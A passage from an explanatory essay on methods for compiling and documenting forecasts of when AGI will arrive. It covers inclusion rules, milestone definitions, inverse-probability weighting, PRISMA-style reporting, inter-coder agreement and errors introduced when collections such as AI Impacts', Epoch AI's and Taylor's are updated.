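Allowing only one entry per organisation is the most direct correction for dependence between entries. The calculation keeps AI Impacts' newer survey, Metaculus's later date and the institute's experts. This removes one early date and two late ones, which moves the median five years earlier.

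The combined effect of two rules isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. Requiring a recent forecast moves the median from 2042 to 2032, and excluding crowd platforms moves it from 2042 to 2047. Applying both rules gives 2047, not the 2037 that adding the shifts would give, because Metaculus supplies two of the three early dates that survive the recency rule. No forecast meets both the peer-review and recency rules.

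These medians move in large steps because the list has no dates between 2032 and 2042, so removing one or two entries can push the median across that gap. Without the Cybernews survey, for example, the recency rule gives about 2040 instead of 2032. A poll of 103 people shouldn't be able to change apparent expert opinion by eight years, and a compiler who reports only 2032 would hide how much that date depends on the poll.

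Some other doubtful choices matter less. Dropping the Cybernews respondents who said AGI already exists moves that survey's median from 2029 to about 2031, but changes none of the medians in the table. Removing the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100 would push both of the institute's dates later, but would change the median in only two rows, the one for the institute's definition and the one that combines recency with no crowd platforms, where the institute's forecasts determine the median.

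Company leaders are missing from this list because few of them give a median year for a defined milestone. 80,000 Hours includes them in a comparison of five groups, which estimates the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI. The dates are 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus, 2029 for Samotsvety, about 2032 for published researchers and 2047 for the 2022 superforecasters. The median of these dates is 2029. Excluding company leaders moves it to 2030 or 2031, a small change given how much people argue over whether to trust them. Including only published researchers moves it to about 2032. The forecasts were made between 2022 and early 2025, so differences between the groups may partly reflect when each forecast was made.

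### Different milestones in one list

Much of the movement in the rule-by-rule table comes from differences in milestone definitions. Excluding crowd platforms removes two of the easier definitions along with Metaculus's users. 80,000 Hours argues that Metaculus's main AGI question is too strict because it requires robotic skills, which currently lag behind other abilities, and too lenient because it doesn't require a system to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs.

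This effect can be large even when the same people answer on the same date. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, with an 80% success rate. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, about two decades before their dates for AGI. A compiler who put both pairs of answers in one list would record a two-decade disagreement among people who may agree completely.

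The superforecasters expected the software milestone two years earlier than the experts did, and AGI three years earlier. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters were more cautious about AI than the experts. In 2022, admitting only people with a forecasting record would therefore have moved the combined date later, whereas now it would move the date slightly earlier.

A compiler using AI Impacts' surveys can also choose between two milestones, HLMI and the automation of all occupations. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives that year's HLMI date as 2059 and describes it as "biasedly not including" the answers about occupations, which were much later than the HLMI answers in 2016. Replacing the two HLMI dates in the seven-entry list with the occupation dates from the same surveys, 2116 and 2098, moves the overall median from 2042 to 2047 and the mean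 from 2039 to 2057. If the compiler accepts only forecasts about occupations, the combined forecast is 2107.

A compiler can also combine the questions about tasks and occupations. AI Impacts did this in its reanalysis of the 2023 survey, where it also took the median of respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean, and fitted curves that matched each person's answers exactly. The combined forecast was 2073, while the usual method gives 2047 for tasks and, in that reanalysis, 2110 for occupations. Most of the difference comes from combining the questions and using medians, since the new curves had little effect.

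The reanalysis reports moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence in using medians. Medians make the combined forecast look more certain because they ignore how extreme the answers on either side are. The combined forecast rises from 20% to 80% between 2048 and 2103, while the original HLMI forecast does so between 2031 and 2110. The same respondents' answers can therefore produce a headline date anywhere from 2047 to 2110, a wider range than the medians from applying each rule to the seven forecasts.

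### Weighting forecasts by their chance of entering

If a compiler knows that some forecasts were less likely to enter the collection, they can give those forecasts more weight. This is called inverse-probability weighting. A forecast that had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$, so the corrected average date is

$$\hat{T} = \frac{\sum_i T_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}.$$

Suppose 50 researchers expect AGI in 2035 and another 50 expect it in 2065, so the average for the whole group is 2050. Those who expect it early have a 40% chance of publishing their forecast, and the others have a 10% chance. The compiler finds 20 early forecasts and five late ones, and their average is 2041.

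Each early forecast represents two and a half people, so it gets a weight of $1/0.4 = 2.5$. Each late forecast gets a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$. Both groups then have a total weight of 50, and the corrected average is 2050.

The correction makes the result depend heavily on a few entries. The five late forecasts have half the total weight, and the 25 entries are only as informative as 16 equally weighted ones. The result also depends on accurately estimating each forecaster's chance of publishing. If the compiler thinks late forecasters had a 5% chance, the weight of each late forecast doubles and the average becomes 2055.

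Survey researchers can estimate the chance of responding for groups they can identify. People in industry responded to the 2023 AI Impacts survey at 61% of the overall rate, so each of their answers would get about 1.6 times the weight of an answer from a group that responded at the average rate. This corrects industry's share of the results, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if people in industry who expect AGI soon were more willing to respond than colleagues who don't.

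Public statements are harder because there is no invitation list. To estimate the chance that a sceptic publishes a date, a compiler would need to know how many sceptics have not published one. A survey could provide an estimate, at least for the people willing to answer it, by asking for their forecast and whether they had ever published one.

Weighting cannot correct for forecasts that had no chance of entering. If the example included a third group of 50 researchers who all expect AGI in 2100 and never publish, the true average would be about 2067, but the corrected average would stay at 2050. There is no entry from that group to give more weight to, and $1/\pi_i$ is undefined when $\pi_i$ is zero.

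The December 2024 AI Impacts survey probably has both problems. According to Portfolio, it went to people who had published at leading venues in 2023. Staff at the leading AI companies who published there had some chance of being included, so the surveyors could give their answers more weight. Colleagues who published nothing there had no chance of being included, so weighting can represent them only by assuming that they think like those who did. But a company that restricts publication may restrict it most for the people closest to its newest systems.

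Inclusion rules also give some forecasts no chance of being included. If a compiler requires a date, giving more weight to sceptics who named one can't recover LeCun's or Mitchell's view unless those sceptics share it. Similarly, giving more weight to the journal articles that remain after a peer-review rule doesn't put Metaculus back in the collection.

The compiler can still work out how much the missing people could matter. Suppose they make up a share $z$ of the group, and $F(t)$ is the share of the remaining people whose median year is $t$ or earlier. The share for the whole group must lie between

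$$(1-z)F(t) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-z)F(t)+z.$$

The lower figure assumes that all the missing people have medians after year $t$, and the upper figure assumes that they all have medians by year $t$. If 20% are missing, the median for the whole group lies between the dates at which $F(t)$ reaches 37.5% and 62.5%. If half are missing, the group's median could be any year.

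## What a collection should document

Epoch AI published each of its forecasts separately, so anyone can reweight them or leave one out. Most collections give readers less to work with. To check how a compiler coded an entry, a reader needs to know:

- the exact wording, with enough context to show what question the forecaster was answering
- the source, with an archived copy
- the date the forecaster made the forecast, as well as the date of publication
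- the forecaster's name and employer at the time
- the milestone, as the forecaster defined it
- the probability, or a note that the forecaster gave none
- any conditions, such as "if AGI arrives this century"
- the coded value, the coding rule and the name of the coder.

For the whole collection, the reader also needs to know where and when the compiler searched, what the inclusion rules were, and which forecasts the compiler excluded and why.

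### One forecast in full

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland back to 2018, with quotations and dates. It contains nearly everything needed for a complete record of Kokotajlo's forecast when AI 2027 came out.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Daniel's median for the intelligence explosion shifted from 2027 to 2028" |
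| Source | Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027* |
| Date published | April 2025 |
| Date made | By February 2025 |
| Forecaster and affiliation | Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project |
| Milestone | An intelligence explosion |
| Probability | 50%, implied by "median" |
| Conditions | None in the quoted sentence |
| Coded value | Mid-2028, as a median for AGI |
| Coder and rule | Eli Lifland, who takes a bare year to mean the middle of that year |
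| Later forecasts | End of 2029 (August 2025), about 2030 (November 2025), December 2030 (January 2026) |

The two dates differ because Kokotajlo had already written in February that his median forecast for AGI was now 2028. Someone compiling forecasts who finds both statements has two reports of the same forecast.

Lifland recorded a statement about an intelligence explosion as a forecast of AGI, which isn't quite the same milestone. Elsewhere in the same series he used statements about a "point of no return" and about automating 99% of fully remote jobs. He works with Kokotajlo and probably knows what Kokotajlo meant, but other readers can judge these choices only because Lifland kept the wording.

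It is just as important that a collection keep the original numbers. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. Lifland tentatively converted these to medians of 2070 and 2050, so an increase of ten percentage points moved the median twenty years earlier. Assuming instead that human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each year, if it hasn't already, gives medians of 2061 and 2047.

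Compilers should sometimes leave a forecast's probability blank. They often include Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it is unclear what probability the company has in mind. The phrase "we expect" suggests more than 50%, so a compiler who enters exactly 50% is recording a median that Anthropic didn't give.

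### What medical reviewers report

Medical researchers have detailed standards for this kind of documentation. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items that researchers should report in a systematic review. They should give their full search terms for every database and website, and the date of the last search. They should state how many people screened each record and whether those people worked independently. They should also cite studies that nearly qualified, explain why they excluded them, and say whether their data and code are public.

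A flow diagram shows how many records remain after each step. The template in *PRISMA 2020 flow diagram for updated systematic reviews* has separate boxes for studies from the previous version, records from databases, and records from websites, organisations and citations. For the MIRI dataset, the diagram would start with 257 predictions, remove the 162 that gave no usable timeline, and carry the other 95 into AI Impacts' revision. To get from 95 to 65, it would need the number removed under each rule and the number added. AI Impacts doesn't give those counts in its description, but a reader could reconstruct many of them from its sheet of deleted entries, which gives reasons for most deletions.

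Medical reviewers often register a protocol, a public plan of the search and analysis, before they begin. If they change the plan, Page and colleagues ask them to describe and explain the changes. A protocol for the MIRI analysis would have shown readers that Armstrong chose the 15-to-25-year band after seeing the data. He later asked other coders to settle their criteria in advance, which is an informal version of a protocol.

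PRISMA is a reporting standard, so a review with one screener and no protocol can satisfy it by reporting both facts. Page and colleagues warn against using the checklist to judge a review's quality. They cite observational studies that link use of the 2009 version to more complete reporting, though this may be because careful authors are more likely to use it.

Most of these items suit forecasts with little change. The search is harder to document because the same search on social media can give different results a week later. The compiler therefore needs to save the results as well as the search terms. Standard tools for assessing bias don't work as well for forecasts either, because they are designed to find flaws in studies, and many forecasts are not studies but remarks, such as a chief executive's comment in an interview. Recording who asked the question and what the speaker stood to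 gain is more useful. A compiler who doesn't want to follow all this can say so, as Sarma and colleagues did when they stated that theirs was not a systematic review.

### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people code the same statements without seeing each other's answers, their disagreements show how much the data depend on interpretation. Reviewers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for agreement that would occur by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula

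$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreements and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category.

Suppose two coders sort 20 invented statements by whether they imply a median before 2040, a median in 2040 or later, or no usable date.

| | Second coder: before 2040 | Second coder: 2040 or later | Second coder: no date | Total |
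|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: before 2040 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| First coder: 2040 or later | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| First coder: no date | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

They agree on 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 statements, so $P_o$ is 0.80. The agreement expected by chance is

$$P_e = \frac{10 \times 8 + 6 \times 7 + 4 \times 5}{20^2} = 0.355,$$

which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.355}{1 - 0.355} \approx 0.69.$$

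Whether an agreement score of 0.69 is good depends on the scale. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how doctors read scans, uses a scale on which 0.69 is "substantial" agreement, though it describes the categories as arbitrary. On the scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, 0.69 is only "moderate" agreement.

Kappa can also be very low when coders agree about almost everything. Suppose both coders place 18 of 20 statements before 2040 but disagree about the other two, with each coder placing a different one in 2040 or later. They agree on 90% of the statements, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. This could easily happen with a collection of statements by AI company leaders, most of whom expect AGI soon. Compilers of forecasts could report both percentage agreement and kappa. *Assessing human–nature connection*, a review of tools for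 auditing wetlands, does this because critics say that percentage agreement overstates how well coders agree and kappa understates it.

The coders must also work independently. In *Antibody Response against Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2*, a medical review that reports kappa, one reviewer screened the studies and the other verified the decisions. Someone who checks a colleague's answer is more likely to agree with it than someone who hasn't seen it, so a kappa from this procedure may be too high.

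Kappa is better suited to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a statement is about AGI, than to years. In its basic form, it counts a disagreement between 2033 and 2039 as no smaller than one between 2027 and 2229. For years, it is simpler to calculate the combined forecast separately from each coder's values. Suppose a collection has undisputed medians of 2031, 2035 and 2050, plus the invented forecast by Vera Lund and McCarthy's "five to 500 years". One coder reads these last two as 2039 and 2229, and the other as 2033 and 2027. The median is 2039 with the first coder's values and 2033 with the second's, while the mean moves from 2077 to 2035. The comparison shows that the mean is useless here and that the median is uncertain by about six years.

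### How five collections compare

Two recent collections show how informal the documentation can be. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* gathers more than 70 predictions about 2026 and later, and scores some earlier ones. She calls the list a convenience sample and says she preferred specific, near-term predictions. The *Forecasting AI Futures Resource Hub* links to predictions on forecasting platforms under 12 headings, from AI capabilities to robots. Its compiler began the database for personal use and chose predictions that seemed interesting.

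| Collection | Search | Coding | Exclusions | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, MIRI dataset | Names the searchers | Stated rules, named coder, extra copy without his dates | Number of undated predictions | One release |
| AI Impacts, revised dataset | Adds predictions it already knew of | Two defined dates per statement | Sheet of deleted entries, most with reasons | Live data, with a warning that the description may be out of date |
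| Epoch AI | Not described | Estimated values in italics, eight people's weights | Two examples with reasons | Note on replaced figures |
| Taylor | Convenience sample | Grouped by year, rule not stated | None listed | Some changes explained in comments |
| *Forecasting AI Futures Resource Hub* | Forecasting platforms | Grouped by subject | None listed | Updates planned, no history on the front page |

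The newer collections could easily adopt three practices from the older ones: Armstrong's extra copy, Epoch AI's individual weights, and AI Impacts' sheet of deleted entries, which lets readers restore any entry they think should have been kept.

None of the five gives a measure of agreement between coders. AI Impacts' recoding of the MIRI statements comes closest, but it used different people and different definitions, so the gap between its dates and Armstrong's doesn't measure how consistently two coders would apply the same rule.

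Taylor groups forecasts under year headings without stating her coding rule, but she seems to file a range under its last year. One forecaster's "1-15 years" appears under 2040, Ilya Sutskever's "five to twenty" under 2045, and another forecaster's "5 to 25 years" under 2050. Armstrong's midpoint rule would give 2033, 2037 and 2040. Kokotajlo's remark that he expected strong AGI in the next 5 to 10 years appears under 2035, although his stated medians that year ranged from 2027 to about 2030. The headings work well as a list of when to check each prediction, but a compiler who mistook them for medians would record the forecasts as several years later than the forecasters meant.

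Readers found two mistakes in the list. Taylor had marked as false a prediction by the user Testingthewaters that a new kind of small language model would match GPT-4 within six months. Testingthewaters replied that the deadline, 1 February 2026, was still a month away and that the original post had given a probability of about 75%. In the corrected list, Taylor, who posts as jessicata, moved the prediction to 2026 and removed the verdict, but still left out the probability.

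The other mistake was leaving out a condition. Taylor had listed under 2035 a forecast from Forethought, a research organisation, that a century of technological progress would happen in a decade. A reader pointed out that the decade would begin only when transformative AI arrived. Taylor agreed that she had been confused and replaced the entry with a different Forethought forecast, about the growth of training runs. It would have been more accurate to keep the original forecast and list it with its condition and no year.

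Some disputes remain even when a collection records the exact wording. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this "false in the relevant sense" because she didn't think the number of lines mattered. A reader replied that lines were a natural measure of the amount of code. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that tracks 56 predictions, marks a claim right or wrong only if the public record is specific enough. That rule avoids some arguments, but it also removes vague predictions from the success rate.

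### How updating causes errors

A compiler who updates only part of a page can leave an old forecast beside a new one. The text of the 80,000 Hours review gives Metaculus's forecast from February 2026, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029. The review's summary table still gives 2027, the figure from January 2025. The table dates the figure, so it isn't wrong, but someone who copies only the year will give a forecast two years too early. The median across the table's five groups is 2029 with either figure.

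The review's title has also changed. *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025) was first published in March 2025, when Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2031. The current version gives 2033. A compiler who finds both titles could count the review twice and mistake the change in Metaculus's forecast for a disagreement between two reviewers.

Epoch AI handled a similar change better. When Samotsvety published a new forecast with much earlier dates than its September 2022 one, Epoch AI replaced the old figures throughout its review and added a note explaining the change. It also gave the exact date of its Metaculus figures, 11 October 2022.

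That precision is useful because crowd forecasts can change a lot in a year. Epoch AI's Metaculus median for that day was 2039, while a table on the Longterm Wiki website gives 2055 for 2022. Both could be right if they come from different months or questions, but the wiki's table doesn't include those details. Its Metaculus column then goes from 2030 in 2025 to November 2027 in 2026, a change labelled as three years earlier. The column has probably switched to Metaculus's easier question about "weakly general AI". On the main AGI question, 80,000 Hours reports that the median moved two years later over roughly the same period.

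Journalists made a related mistake with the AI Futures Project's forecasts. The Guardian and three other newspapers compared 2027, which the group had considered the single most likely year, with the output of its newer model at median settings. They also assumed the model's default settings were Kokotajlo's, but they were Lifland's. In January 2026 Lifland's median for AGI was January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median had moved later by about two and a half years, from mid-2028 to December 2030. The group accepted some of the blame, because it hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. It has since put a note at the top of its history directing readers to its newer forecasts.

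Silent edits are harder to detect. Neither of Taylor's corrections is noted in the list, so a reader has to search the comments or compare an older copy. If no older copy exists, nobody can establish what the page used to say. Archiving each source, and the collection at each update, solves this. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, gets much the same benefit by publishing its forecasts in dated yearly editions and later marking them as hits or misses.

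Researchers who test AI systems on past events have faced the same problem on a large scale. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gave AI systems questions from earlier dates and used a language model to check web pages for later information. In 302,561 reviews, the model withheld 16.0% of the pages. This shows that a live page is an unreliable record of what people knew or believed on an earlier date. The figure doesn't estimate how often people edit their forecasts, since a page that was simply published later can also contain later information.

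### Documentation and speed

Full documentation takes time, and forecasts go out of date while the compiler works. Kokotajlo's stated median moved four times in the twelve months to January 2026.

The delay depends mostly on the size of the collection. Suppose a full record takes 20 minutes and a second coder needs another 10. A collection of 95 forecasts, the size of the original MIRI dataset, would take about 48 hours. That is a little over a working week, much less than the two years that expert surveys have typically taken to reach a journal. A collection of 2,000 forecasts would take 1,000 hours, or about half a year for one person, and some entries would be out of date before it was finished.

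Compilers of large collections can reduce the delay by saving forecasts first and coding them later. They need to save the wording, date, context and an archived copy when they find a forecast, because these can become impossible to recover. Anyone can code a saved statement years later, so the compiler can publish the uncoded statements first and add medians in a numbered update. Page and colleagues intend PRISMA to cover such continually updated reviews, which medical researchers call living reviews.

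The second coder can work on a sample. Coding 30 statements twice takes five extra hours and gives a rough estimate of the coding's reliability. If the coders agree on 80% of the sample, the agreement rate for the whole collection is probably between about 66% and 94%. A sample of this size is enough to reveal serious confusion about the rules, but not to distinguish good coding from excellent coding.

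Software could save more time. One reader of Taylor's list suggested automatically collecting the predictions of about 100 prominent commentators and having a language model convert them into structured data. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. The checks in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* cost about $1,200 in total, less than half a cent per review. In a comparison with more careful checks, quick checks had admitted only 14 pages, or 0.5%, that the careful ones flagged as containing later information.

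But those results come from comparing a language model with itself, so they don't show how often both checks missed the same thing. Deciding whether "within thirty years" is a range or a deadline is also a different task from spotting later information, and two copies of one model may agree on the wrong answer every time. A compiler who uses a model for coding should compare a sample of its answers with a person's, and publish the statements alongside the codes.
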